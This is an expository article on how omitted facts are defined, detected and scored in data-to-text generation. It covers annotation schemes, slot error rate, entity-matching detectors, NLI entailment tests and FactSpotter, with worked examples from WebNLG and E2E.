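# Detecting omitted facts in data-to-text generation, and why omissions are harder to predict than distortions

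## Data-to-text generation and its errors of content

Data-to-text generation produces prose from structured input, such as a table, a database, a set of records or a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts about people, places and things and the links between them. Gardent's *Verbalising Knowledge Graphs into Multiple Languages* lists question answering, fact checking and summarisation among the uses of language interfaces to such data. The program that writes the text, called the generator, should convey the facts in the data. It can fail by omitting some of them, getting some of them wrong, or adding material that the data do not contain.

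Researchers have paid much more attention to invented content than to missing content. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) examined missing and misstated content together and found that simple properties of the input predicted misstated names and numbers fairly well but missing ones poorly.

### How a graph becomes a text

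In that study the input is a small graph of facts. Each fact is a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The subjects and objects are the entities, a term that covers dates and numbers as well as names. One of the graphs has five triples, four of them about the Turkish art historian Nurhan Atasoy:

| Subject | Relation | Object | In the generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurhan Atasoy | award | State Award for Superior Achievement | present, both names wrong |
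| Istanbul | populationMetroDensity | 2691.0 | correct |
| Nurhan Atasoy | residence | Turkey | absent |
| Nurhan Atasoy | birthPlace | Reşadiye | present, person's name wrong |
| Nurhan Atasoy | residence | Istanbul | present, person's name wrong |

A language model takes in text, so the first step is to flatten the graph into a single line. Faille and colleagues wrote the triples one after another, with no markers between them. Reordering the triples sometimes changed the output, even though their order doesn't affect their meaning. Other researchers add markers. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, put one before each subject, relation and object, and gave recent models such as GPT-5 mini the same input format as older ones. GPT-5 mini often treated the markers as names and wrote about an "Entity H" when the prompt only asked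 for text from the graph, but a more detailed prompt prevented this.

The 2024 study used two generators, BART and, for a shorter check, T5. Both are pretrained language models that the researchers trained further on WebNLG, a standard collection of graphs paired with human-written texts. In each model, an encoder turns the input line into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In the study's version of BART, each vector has 1,024 numbers. A decoder then writes the text from left to right, one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the words already written. No step checks which triples the text has already expressed. The model has only learned from examples that texts tend to cover their graphs. Most recent large language models have no separate encoder, and a single network takes in the prompt and continues it.

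For the Atasoy graph, BART produced "Reşadiye born and Istanbul based, Guran Ataturk, won the State Award for Superior_Excellence." A second sentence gave the population density of Istanbul correctly. Three of the graph's six distinct entities appear correctly in the text: Istanbul, Reşadiye and the number 2691.0. The text omits Turkey and distorts the other two entities, changing Nurhan Atasoy to Guran Ataturk and Superior Achievement to Superior Excellence.

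### Omission, distortion and addition

An omission is input content that the text should express but does not, like Turkey here. A distortion is an entity that appears in the text in a partly wrong form, like the two damaged names. An addition, often called a hallucination, is content in the text that the input does not support.

To apply the first two definitions, Faille and colleagues had three annotators mark every input entity as mentioned, not mentioned or distorted. Their labels agreed substantially but far from perfectly. The annotators were told to look only for the entity, even if the text was ungrammatical or made no sense, and to accept small differences in form. "May 27th 1703" counts as a mention of 1703-05-27, and "Appleton" as a mention of Appleton, Wisconsin. An entity still counts as mentioned if the text leaves out an accent, space or capital letter, or the bracketed part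 of a name such as "The Honeymoon Killers (American band)". Changes beyond these are distortions. In the annotated texts, 1997 became 1996, Lionsgate became Lionsburg, 177539.0 became 1777539, and St. Louis moved from Missouri to Mississippi.

The researchers set no formal threshold between an omission and a distortion, and left the decision to the annotators. Some of the resulting differences are easy to defend. In one text about a Philippine media company, the closest match to the entity "GMA Network Center" was the name of the parent company, GMA Network, and the annotator marked the entity as omitted. Another text had "GMA Center", which the annotator marked as distorted. The annotations of two texts about the astronaut Alan Shepard are harder to defend. The data gave 1959 as the year NASA selected him, but both texts said he graduated in 1957 and joined NASA "the same year". One annotator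 counted 1959 as mentioned and another counted it as distorted. A strict reader could equally call it an omission, because neither text contains the date.

Complete substitutions are also hard to classify under the scheme. In an example from *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2021), the graph is about the musician Andrew Rayel, but the text is about Aaron Turner. This could be a single, badly distorted name, or an omission of Rayel together with an addition of Turner. The paper lists it as a hallucination.

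*XQDT*, an automatic checker (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026), distinguishes incorrect triples from omitted ones differently, by counting the wrong parts in each triple. A triple is incorrect if one of its three parts is wrong or if its subject and object are swapped. It counts as omitted if two or more parts are wrong, on the ground that nobody could recognise the original fact in the text. By this rule, a text with "Berlin is the capital of Germany" omits the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

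A literal reading of the rule gives a surprising two omissions in the Atasoy text: the residence in Turkey, and the award, because both of its names are wrong. Two other triples are incorrect, because only the person's name is wrong in them, and one, the population density, is correct. The annotators of the 2024 study, who worked entity by entity, found one omission in the same text. Both counts follow from their own definitions, so an omission rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the unit is an entity or a triple, and how much must be wrong before a distortion counts as an omission.

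### Missing facts whose entities are present

A triple can be missing from a text even when all of its entities are present. If someone deleted the words "Istanbul based" from the Atasoy text, the fact that Atasoy lives in Istanbul would be lost. Every entity would keep its label, however, because Istanbul would still appear in the sentence about population density and Atasoy would still appear under the wrong name. This problem especially affects the entity that a graph is mainly about. Nurhan Atasoy is the subject of four of the five triples, but a single mention anywhere in the text is enough for the label "mentioned".

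If Turkey appears nowhere in the text, even as a pronoun, the text cannot fully express the triple that contains it. Mentioning every entity is therefore necessary for a faithful text, but a 2021 study by Faille and colleagues provides some evidence that it is not sufficient. They examined 41 texts that human raters had given the lowest mark for meaning, although an automatic search had found over 90% of the entities in each. In 25 of these, no entity was missing but the text was still wrong, usually because of an error in the relation.

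Priyanka and colleagues invented an extreme example to instruct their automatic judges: "A Severed Wasp is the author of Madeleine L'Engle." The sentence names both the novel and the novelist but reverses their relation. Strictly, errors like this are misstated relations, while the deleted "Istanbul based" is an omission, but a check that only looks for entities misses both.

### When silence is an error

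Whether leaving something out of the text is an error depends on the task. WebNLG strictly requires the text to express all of the graph and nothing else, so anything left out is an omission. An editor might well cut "Turkey" from a sentence that already places Atasoy in Istanbul, and most readers would lose nothing. The annotators still marked Turkey as omitted, because they were told to check only whether the entity is in the text.

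Many other tasks call for selection. A football report that included every figure from a table of player statistics would be unreadable, so the generator has to choose, and leaving out a figure is an error only if it belonged in the report. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, check for omissions by testing whether the text implies each input fact. They consider this test appropriate where the generator must express everything. Where it has to select, they would check only for additions, unless someone supplies a list of the selected facts to use in place of the full input. Without such a list, omissions can't be identified, and drawing one up is partly a matter of editorial judgement.

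A similar doubt applies to collections in which the texts match their graphs only loosely. Priyanka and colleagues cite a figure of 58.1% unused triples for one of these, GenWiki. A generator trained on such pairs learns from many texts that omit part of the graph, so it seems odd to count its own omissions as failures at the task it learned. This is the main reason Priyanka and colleagues tested their models on WebNLG and on DART, a related collection, where they consider the mismatch negligible.

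### Precision and recall of content

When a text has to cover every fact in the graph, precision and recall are used to score what it includes and what it omits. Precision is the share of the facts in the text that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the graph that the text correctly conveys. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025), in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, score three possible texts for a graph of three triples about the astronaut Alan Bean, which give his date of birth (15 March 1932), place of birth (Wheeler, Texas) and degree (a B.S. from the University of Texas at Austin in 1955). The F1 column below is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R).

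| Content of the text | Precision (P) | Recall (R) | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 2 omissions |
| Place of birth; part in the Apollo 12 mission | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 1 addition, 2 omissions |
| Date of birth, place of birth and degree | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 | none |

Bean did fly on Apollo 12, but the phrase is still an addition because the graph does not contain it, and both scores measure agreement with the input, not truth. Soto Martinez and colleagues also count a triple as omitted if the text expresses only part of it. If a text named the university but left out the year, they would count the whole degree triple as omitted.

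Distortions need a place in these scores as well. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues give them one by counting correct (C), incorrect (I), omitted (O) and extra (E) triples:

- precision = C / (C + I + E)
- recall = C / (C + I + O)

An omission therefore lowers only recall and an addition lowers only precision, while an incorrect triple lowers both. Under their rule, the Atasoy text has a recall of 1/5. Counting intact entities instead gives 3 out of 6. These definitions allow a generator to reach perfect precision by writing very little, as in the first Bean text.

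That text also illustrates why omissions are hard to notice. Its only sentence, "Alan Bean was born on March 15, 1932", is fluent and true. A distortion leaves a wrong word that a reader may catch. Someone who knows the film business may stumble over "Lionsburg", and a careful reader can look up a suspicious date. An addition leaves a phrase whose source a reader can ask for. An omission leaves nothing in the text to question, so someone who has only the text cannot tell whether it is a complete account of a thinly documented astronaut or one third of a fuller account.

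Even people who have the data in front of them may overlook omissions. In the human evaluation of the 2017 WebNLG competition, raters judged on a scale from 1 to 3 whether each text correctly represented the data. In their 2021 study, Faille and colleagues identified seven texts that had scored 2 or more although the automatic search had found fewer than 40% of the entities. Six of the seven lacked entities, and the seventh was garbled. Six cases among about two thousand texts are weak evidence, and a score of 2 may mean that the raters noticed the omissions but were lenient.

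Omissions can be the easier kind of error for an automatic checker to find when it has the graph. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained several models on WebNLG pairs with artificial errors and scored how accurately each model listed the faulty triples. One of the better models, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, reached an F1 of 96.8% for omitted triples and 79.2% for added ones. The researchers' explanation is that the checker can copy an omitted triple from the input, but has to find an added fact in the prose and work out its triple.

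## Finding omissions by matching names and values

The simplest automatic check searches the text for each name or value in the input. If the input gives a restaurant's area as "riverside" and the text doesn't contain that word, the program records an omission. But writers can express the same value in many ways, such as "near the river", so most of the work in building a checker is deciding what counts as a match.

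### Slot error rate

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems have long used checks of this kind. Their inputs are short lists of attributes, called slots, with values, such as food[English] or area[riverside]. In *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) built a generator for restaurants and hotels in San Francisco, with 12 slots in each domain. They replaced values in the training texts, such as restaurant names, with placeholders, so the generator learned to write placeholders too. They could then find omissions just by counting placeholders. The error rate is (p + q)/N, where p is the number of missing slots, q the number of redundant ones and N the number of slots in the input. The method fails for slots that have no value to replace, such as whether a restaurant allows children, because a text can express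 a yes-or-no fact without any fixed word.

Reed, Oraby and Walker (2018), in *Can Neural Generators for Dialogue Learn Sentence Planning and Discourse Structuring?*, instead wrote patterns that search the finished text for each attribute and its value. They computed the slot error rate (SER) as

- SER = (S + D + I + H) / N

where S is the number of substitutions (slots with a wrong value), D the number of deletions, I insertions, H hallucinations and N the number of slots in the input. Other researchers define the extra material slightly differently, and some count repetitions. Omissions are the deletions, so D/N is the omission rate.

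Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, rebuilt the patterns as regular expressions, search formulas that allow for alternative wordings. They ran them on E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions by crowd workers. One input has seven slots: the name Cotto, coffee shop, English food, a price of less than £20, a low customer rating, the riverside area, and a location near The Portland Arms. One worker wrote "Cotto is a cheap coffee shop with one-star located near The Portland Arms." The script matched "cheap" to the price and "one-star" to the rating, but found neither the food nor the area. These two deletions give an SER of 2/7, or 29%.

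A second worker left out the price and wrongly placed Cotto in the city centre. This is one deletion and one substitution, so the SER is again 2/7, and only the separate counts distinguish the two texts. The script could recognise the wrong area because "city centre" is one of the few values the slot can take.

A third worker wrote "a price range of £20". A person would probably call this a slightly wrong price, but the script recorded the price as missing because no pattern matched the phrase. The same happens with any wording the patterns don't cover, whether it is wrong or a good paraphrase.

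The rate can also exceed 100%, as *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) points out, because a text can contain more errors than its input has slots. It also counts every slot the text leaves out as an error, even when the text doesn't need to express it. *Natural Language Generation at Scale* (2019) describes a system that answers a question with "1792". The answer is correct, but the formula counts three missing slots.

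### Why patterns suit narrow domains

An E2E input has at most eight attributes, so one person can list most of the ways people express them. Dušek and colleagues tuned their patterns on 500 examples. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) describes another rule-based checker, which took dozens of hours to develop and covers three dialogue datasets.

Pattern matching works best on machine-written text. When Dušek and colleagues checked their script by hand on 200 human-written descriptions, it had misjudged 4.2% of the slots and made at least one mistake in 39 of the texts. In 400 texts by the neural generator TGen, it made mistakes in only two. Neural generators tend to use frequent phrasings, which a list of patterns covers first. Dušek and Kasner also compared an E2E script of this kind with expert labels. On human-written texts, it caught every faulty one, but about 22% of the texts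 it flagged were fine.

By the script's count, TGen, trained on the original E2E data, had a slot error rate (SER) of 4.27%, and missing slots made up 4.11 percentage points of this. A hand check of 100 of its texts found 22 missing slots and no added or wrong ones. The script can also help prevent omissions. TGen writes several candidate texts and picks the one that seems to have the fewest slot errors. Without this step, its SER was 15.94%. It was 4.27% when TGen's own trained classifier judged the candidates and 1.80% when the script did. The last figure is somewhat flattering, since the same script both chose and scored the texts.

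*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports on the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition on these restaurant data. The organisers used a similar script alongside human ratings. A system named Sheff2 ranked first for naturalness, which raters judged without seeing the data, but the script found missing information in 94% of its texts. For a coffee shop with a rating of 3 out of 5, Sheff2 wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." The sentence reads naturally, but it calls the coffee shop a pub and omits the rating. When raters saw the data and judged overall quality, Sheff2 ranked in the lowest group.

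In the same competition, the script found no errors in the texts of TUDA, a system that fills in hand-written templates, while crowd workers accepted only 74% of them. The crowd workers were unreliable and overestimated errors, but the organisers still attribute part of TUDA's perfect score to its small set of templates, which the script's patterns probably covered well.

Without patterns for alternative wordings, matching does much worse. In *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) generated Spanish weather reports from tables of sky conditions for 32 zones of Galicia. Their detector searched for the exact values, accepted no synonyms, and reported omissions in 160 of 272 texts. In one case the table had "high clouds" and the text had "open skies will prevail", which a meteorologist considered a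 valid description. The meteorologist also found many of the real omissions acceptable, and sometimes preferred them to a full list of values. The 160 texts therefore include paraphrases the detector missed and reasonable omissions, as well as errors.

WebNLG is harder to cover with hand-written patterns than restaurant data because its graphs describe astronauts, films, monuments and universities, and nobody can list in advance every name that might occur. Dušek and Kasner consider hand-written scripts workable only in limited domains.

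### A detector for entities in any domain

Faille and colleagues built a more general detector for their 2021 study. It ignores relations and searches only for entities, which make up two thirds of the elements in the input. It combines several methods:

1. **Entity linking.** A program named REL finds names in the text and connects them to entries in DBpedia, the knowledge base behind the WebNLG graphs. The detector keeps the links that lead to an entity in the input graph.
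2. **Approximate string matching.** The detector compares every short sequence of words in the text with every input entity. It measures their edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. It normalises this number for length and accepts a match if the result is at most 0.4.
3. **Synonyms.** A dictionary adds other names for the entities, from DBpedia and from hand-written rules for places and quantities. The researchers extended it by hand when they noticed entities that the detector had missed, but report that the dictionary improved the results only slightly.
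4. **Pronouns.** A second program, Stanza, works out which names the pronouns refer to. The detector assigns any remaining pronoun to the entity that the graph is mainly about.
5. **Dates.** A further tool converts dates in the text and in the graph to a common format, so that "27th December 2012" matches 2012-12-27.

If the methods find overlapping mentions, the detector keeps the one with the smallest edit distance, or the longest if there is a tie.

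Faille (2023), in *Data-Based Natural Language Generation*, describes the full string-matching procedure. The detector takes the closest pair of word sequence and entity, records it as a match, and removes that sequence and any that overlap with it. It then repeats this with the next closest pair until the smallest remaining distance is above 0.4. The removal matters for one WebNLG text about a monument, whose graph has both Adams County, Pennsylvania, and Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, but which names only Cumberland County. The two names share their last two words, so they differ by at most 10 edits. Divided by the 31 characters of the longer name, that gives a distance of at most about 0.32, which is close enough for a match. Without the removal, the mention of Cumberland County could also count as a mention of Adams County.

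The score for a text, which the researchers call entity-based semantic adequacy, is a simple proportion:

- score = entities found in the text / entities in the input graph

The monument graph has four entities: the monument, the year 2000 and the two counties. The detector found all except Adams County, so the score is 0.75.

### How accurate the detector is

Faille and colleagues tested the detector on 25,173 pairs of graphs and human-written texts from WebNLG in which other researchers had marked every mention of an entity by hand. For example, the sentence "Aleksandra Kovač began her musical career in 1990, she performs soul music" mentions the singer three times, as "Aleksandra Kovač", "her" and "she". The detector reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.74, so about a quarter of the mentions it reported were not among the hand-marked ones, and it missed about a quarter of the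 hand-marked ones. Some disagreements were only about where a mention begins or ends. When the researchers allowed small differences between the detected and hand-marked strings, precision rose to 0.83 and recall to 0.82.

These figures measure how well a detector finds mentions, which can differ considerably from how well it finds omissions. A detector that finds "Aleksandra Kovač" but misses "her" and "she" has missed two of three mentions, yet it still correctly reports the singer as present. If it misses the only mention of an entity, it wrongly reports an omission.

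Faille and colleagues (2024) compared the detector's reports with omissions that annotators had labelled by hand. Precision was 0.52 and recall 0.66, so nearly half of the reported omissions were not omissions by the annotators' definition, and some of these were distortions. The true recall may be lower than 0.66 because the researchers used the detector to choose which texts to annotate. If it found nothing missing in a text, the annotators usually didn't see that text, and omissions in unseen texts went uncounted.

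### Results for 25 WebNLG systems

Faille and colleagues applied the detector to the output of 25 systems, nine from the 2017 WebNLG competition and 16 from the 2020 competition. The share of texts with at least one undetected entity ranged from 10% to 77% across the 2017 systems. For the 2020 systems it ranged from 3% to 51%, with an average of 17% and a median of 10%. The neural systems of 2020 were mostly versions of T5 and BART, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for current models.

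The researchers also ran a version of the detector in reverse, looking for names in the text that had no counterpart in the graph. It flagged far fewer texts. For bt5, a T5 system, it flagged 2% of texts, while 20% had an undetected entity in the original search. The comparison is rough because the reverse search used only the entity linker, so it could find only names the linker recognised.

For five of the 2020 systems, the researchers then checked by hand whether the undetected entities were absent from the text. The last column gives the share that were present.

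| System | Type | Texts with an undetected entity | BLEU rank (of 16) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RALI | rule-based | 3% | 11 | 100% |
| Huawei | T5 | 4% | 12 | 81% |
| FBConvAI | BART | 9% | 3 | 52% |
| bt5 | T5 | 20% | 5 | 49% |
| Orange | BART | 48% | 14 | 13% |

None of the omissions that the detector reported for RALI were real. The 51 flagged texts involved only nine distinct entities, which the detector failed to recognise each time they appeared. For Orange, a weak neural system, 87% of the reported omissions in the sample were real.

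The false-alarm rate will tend to be higher for better systems even if the detector works equally well on all of them. If it fails to recognise 50 entities that are present in each system's output, all 50 reports are false for a system that omits nothing, but only 50 of 400 are false for a system that omits 350 entities. The detector can therefore identify a system that omits many entities, but a difference between 3% and 4% means very little. False alarms also inflate the 17% average, though omissions that the detector missed would lower it.

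### The contrast with BLEU

The ranks in the table come from BLEU, a standard score of word overlap. BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in a generated text, from one to four words long, also occur in texts that people wrote for the same input. The score is lower if the generated text is too short. An omission removes words but does not make the remaining ones less similar to the human texts, so BLEU may penalize omissions mainly through this length penalty.

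One text from the 2020 competition is about an album by the Velvet Underground. It correctly gives the places of recording, one record label and the preceding album, but leaves out a second label, the release date and the running time. The detector found five of the eight entities, a score of 0.63, yet the text's BLEU score was 41.3 out of 100, which Faille and colleagues count as high. Whole systems can also score well on BLEU when the detector finds entities missing from their texts. For five of the eight systems with the best BLEU scores, the detector failed to find at least one entity in 10% to 22% of texts. RALI, which had the lowest share of such texts, ranked only eleventh by BLEU.

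Human raters in the 2020 competition rated how well each text covered the data. Among 470 texts with at least one undetected entity, these ratings correlated at 0.57 with the entity score and 0.30 with BLEU. The entity score is clearly closer to the human ratings, although the detector itself selected the 470 texts.

As in 2017, the raters sometimes gave high marks to texts with omissions. One graph about the song "Mermaid" has seven entities. The generated text omits both genres, the songwriter and the running time, and garbles the title of the preceding song. The detector found two of the seven entities, a score of 0.29, while the raters gave the text 99.3 out of 100 for coverage. In the 2020 data, Faille and colleagues found four texts with a high human mark for content and an entity score below 0.4, and all four did lack entities. Four texts are too few for a general conclusion, but here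 the detector's scores reflected the omissions better than the human marks did.

### Wrong relations and distorted names

A high entity score is much weaker evidence that a text is correct. For the film *English Without Tears*, the graph gives the composer, the editor and the running time. One system called the composer, Nicholas Brodszky, the film's "draft team" and the running time a "draft pick". All four entities are present, so the text scores 1.0. The monument text similarly places the monument in Cumberland County, but the graph places it in Adams County, with Cumberland County to the north. The text's score of 0.75 reflects only the missing name.

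Of 20 texts from 2020 that people marked low for content but that had an entity score above 0.9, 15 had wrong or invented relations. Three were correct despite the low mark.

Loose string matching creates a different problem by accepting wrong names. If a generator writes "Willingdon", a village in Sussex, instead of "Wellington", it has changed two of the ten letters. The distance is 2/10 = 0.2, half of what the detector allows, so the detector counts Wellington as found. A ten-letter name could have four wrong letters and still pass.

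The detector can accept a long name even when a whole word is wrong. In the Atasoy text, it accepted the award for "Superior Excellence" as a mention of the State Award for Superior Achievement. The correct name has 36 characters, and replacing its last word takes at most 11 edits, so the distance is no more than 0.31. The detector did not accept "Guran Ataturk" as a mention of Nurhan Atasoy, because six edits in 13 characters make a distance of 0.46. It therefore reported Atasoy as missing, along with Turkey, and the text scores 4/6, or 0.67. The annotators had marked both wrong names as distortions, but the detector counted the first as a mention and the second as an omission.

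A stricter threshold would not solve this. "Resadiye" differs from "Reşadiye" in one character out of eight, a distance of 0.125, and the annotators would accept it because they ignored missing accents. "Wallington" is closer to "Wellington", at a distance of 0.1, but it is a different town. Any threshold loose enough to accept "Resadiye" would therefore also accept "Wallington".

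## Finding omissions by testing whether the text implies each fact

A search for names can't detect a missing fact if both of its entities appear elsewhere in the text. A stricter check is whether the text entails the fact, meaning that someone who read only the text could conclude that the fact is true. Models for natural language inference (NLI) take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither (neutral).

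### A separate test for each fact

Dušek and Kasner used an existing NLI model, a version of RoBERTa, without training it further. The model expects sentences, so they turned each triple into one with a template, such as "X is located in the Y" for a restaurant's area. Where they had no template for a relation, they used the general form "The [relation] of X is Y". The generated text is the premise, and each fact in turn is the hypothesis. A fact counts as omitted unless entailment is the most probable of the three outcomes.

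In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | omission |
| The text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | expressed |
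| Both facts | The text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | addition |

The third test runs in the opposite direction, checking whether the facts entail the text. They do not, because they do not mention children, so the method reports an addition. It also gives the text a confidence score, which is the lowest of the three entailment probabilities, here 0.04.

Dušek and Kasner can identify which facts are omitted because the input is already a list, so they can test each fact separately. If they had joined the facts into one hypothesis, a failed test would not have revealed which fact was missing. The text isn't divided into facts this way, and one clause can express several, so someone would have to extract them before testing each one. The researchers therefore test whether the input facts together support the whole text. If that test fails, something in the text is unsupported, but the method can't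 identify what.

Unlike a search for entities, this test would notice if the words "Istanbul based" were missing from the text about Nurhan Atasoy.

The test also marks distorted facts as omitted, because the text does not imply them. A sentence about the birthplace of "Guran Ataturk" does not imply Atasoy's birthplace. A strict entailment test would mark all four triples about Atasoy as omitted, although the human annotators found only one omitted entity.

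A text with the wrong year contradicts the fact, while a text with no year is neutral. Dušek and Kasner did not use this distinction to tell distortions from omissions, and their own example suggests that it would be unreliable. The sentence about children does not rule out that Blue Spice is a pub, so the correct outcome is "neutral", but the model gave contradiction a probability of 0.87. Distorted names create the reverse problem. Strictly speaking, a text about Guran Ataturk is neutral about Nurhan Atasoy, just as if it had left Atasoy out.

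### Accuracy on restaurants and on WebNLG

Dušek and Kasner first tested the method on 13,230 restaurant descriptions from the E2E competition, using eight hand-written templates. They compared its results with those of the pattern-matching script for the same data. The two agreed on 91.1% of texts with four labels (correct, omission, addition, or both errors) and on 93.3% with two (correct or faulty).

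The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements by hand and sided with the entailment method in 45 and with the script in 34. One text offered "Cheap Chinese food for all the family". The script reported that the restaurant's family-friendliness was missing, probably because it had no pattern for that phrase, while the NLI model recognised the paraphrase. But the model rejected "cheap" as expressing "less than £20", a wording the script's patterns cover.

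Expert labels allow a fairer comparison. On 400 texts by the generator TGen, the entailment method chose the right one of the four labels 97.8% of the time, and the script 99.5%. On 200 human-written descriptions, the method was right 60% of the time and the script 82%. The method's lower accuracy on these was partly due to the value "restaurant", which the researchers consider unreliable in these data. Without that value, the method found 97.6% of the faulty human-written texts.

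WebNLG was harder for the entailment method, which agreed with human ratings on 77.5% of 2,230 texts from the 2017 competition. Texts with an average rating of at least 2.5 out of 3 counted as correct, and the rest as faulty. The method flagged 77.2% of the faulty texts, and 79.6% of the texts it flagged were faulty. These figures cover errors of every kind, because the raters gave each text one score for meaning, with no separate record of omissions. The number of triples in the input barely affected how often the method disagreed with the raters.

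Dušek and Kasner also rechecked 100 of the WebNLG disagreements. The human rating was right in 51 and the entailment method in 42, while in the other seven both were wrong or the answer was unclear. Raters had scored some texts below the 2.5 threshold for no apparent reason, including an accurate sentence about the location of a Romanian university. They also marked down accurate texts that were clumsy or badly organised. If the raters were wrong in 42% of all the disagreements, the method's accuracy would rise from 77.5% to about 87%. This estimate assumes that the method and the raters were right whenever they agreed, and it relies on Dušek and Kasner's judgements of their own method.

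### How a template can cause a false omission

Many of the method's mistakes come from its templates. For WebNLG, the researchers extracted the templates automatically from human-written texts about single triples. A text with "X was French" yields the template "X was Y" for nationality. This works for "French", but WebNLG often gives the nationality in another form, such as "United States" or "French people".

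One text correctly reports that René Goscinny and Albert Uderzo created Asterix, "the former being a french national". From the graph, the templates produced these hypotheses:

- The creator of Asterix (comicsCharacter) is René Goscinny.
- The creator of Asterix (comicsCharacter) is Albert Uderzo.
- René Goscinny was French people.

The method reported an omission although the text expresses all three facts. The researchers blame the label "(comicsCharacter)", which is part of the entity's name in the database and which a writer would have no reason to copy. The third hypothesis is ungrammatical, which may also have contributed. In the sample of 100 disagreements, they found 22 with inaccurate templates and seven with badly formatted values.

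Better templates would probably help. On the restaurant data, replacing the general form "The [relation] of X is Y" with hand-written templates raised four-label accuracy from 84.6% to 91.1%. On WebNLG, automatically extracted templates raised accuracy only from 76.8% to 77.5%. But WebNLG has hundreds of relations, so writing a good template for each would require much of the manual work that the method was meant to avoid.

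### FactSpotter

A model trained on the triples doesn't need templates. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, by Harkous, Groves and Saffari, describes DataTuner, an early system with a trained checker. A language model writes several texts, and a "semantic fidelity classifier" helps to choose among them.

In *FactSpotter*, Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023) trained a small classifier that reads a triple and a text together and gives the probability that the text expresses the triple. A fact counts as missing if its probability is below 0.5. The score for a text is the average over its triples.

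The correct training examples are triples paired with the human-written texts for their graphs. For each of these, the researchers made one faulty example, changing the triple in 90% of cases and deleting words from the text in the other 10%. For the triple (The Myth of Sisyphus, author, Albert Camus), they could replace Camus with Simone de Beauvoir in the triple, or cut the text to "The Myth of Sisyphus was written". They made new faulty examples for every pass through the data so that the classifier would not memorise them.

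FactSpotter does not separate omissions from distortions, because its training examples of both have the same label, "not expressed". The deleted words imitate an omission, and the change of author creates the kind of mismatch that a distortion would. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier can't determine the type of error and suggest a second classifier for that.

On test pairs made in a similar way, FactSpotter was right on 99.1% of pairs for the 2017 version of WebNLG and 95.2% for the 2020 version. On the 2020 version, it wrongly rejected 663 (6.4%) of the 10,300 facts that the text did express. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of facts in a text. If the mistakes were independent, a correct text with two facts would have a 12% chance of at least one.

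Zhang and colleagues also ran the classifier on the output of T5-based generators. It flagged at least one fact as missing in 5.8% of the WebNLG 2017 texts and 12.6% of the 2020 texts. False alarms could account for much of the second figure, although they may be rarer on generated texts, whose wording is more predictable. Even among the 20 texts from 2020 with the lowest FactSpotter scores, four were correct paraphrases.

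The classifier is more reliable for comparing whole systems than for judging single texts, because its errors partly cancel out when scores are averaged. Across the 16 systems of the 2020 competition, its average scores correlated at 0.91 with human ratings of how well the texts covered the data, compared with 0.53 for BLEU. The ratings of one annotator correlated at 0.93 with those of the others.

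FactSpotter can also act during generation, as a running check of which facts the text has already expressed. At each step, the researchers add a term to the log-probability of every possible next token:

- added term = λ × the sum over all facts of (1 − p_before) × log p_after

Here p_before and p_after are FactSpotter's probabilities that the text expresses the fact before and after the new token is added, and λ, set to 0.15, controls the strength of the effect. A fact already in the text has a p_before near 1, so it has little effect on which token is chosen. If a fact is still missing, tokens that help express it become more likely to be chosen.

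With this change, the average FactSpotter score of a T5 generator on WebNLG 2020 rose from 93.6 to 95.1, and its BLEU score did not fall. The same classifier guided the generator and scored its output, so the researchers also read the 20 texts from another T5-based generator whose scores had risen most. Twelve had become more accurate, three were only reworded, and five still had factual errors.

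### Training on altered graphs

Soto Martinez and colleagues trained a model to estimate precision and recall separately. They started from a multilingual NLI model and kept only its output for entailment. To estimate recall, they use the text as the premise and the graph as the hypothesis, and they swap the two for precision.

This training needs texts with known precision and recall. It is hard to remove exactly one fact from a sentence automatically, but easy to add a triple to a graph or remove one. The researchers therefore left the texts unchanged and altered the graphs. If the original graph matches the text and the altered graph shares k triples with it, then

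- precision = k / number of triples in the original graph
- recall = k / number of triples in the altered graph

For example, the original graph for the text "Alice is an American writer" has two triples, one for Alice's occupation and one for her country.

| Altered graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is a writer | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| Alice is a writer; her country is the USA; she was born on 1 January 2000 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
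| Alice is a writer; her country is Mexico | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alice's country is the USA; Bob's country is the USA | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second graph simulates an omission, since the text lacks the date of birth. In the third, the text gives the wrong country, which is a distorted fact. In the fourth, the text omits Bob and adds Alice's occupation. The last two graphs have identical scores, so the metric can't distinguish one distorted fact from an omission combined with an addition. It also doesn't identify which facts are missing. A recall of 0.5 for a graph of four triples suggests only that two are missing or wrong.

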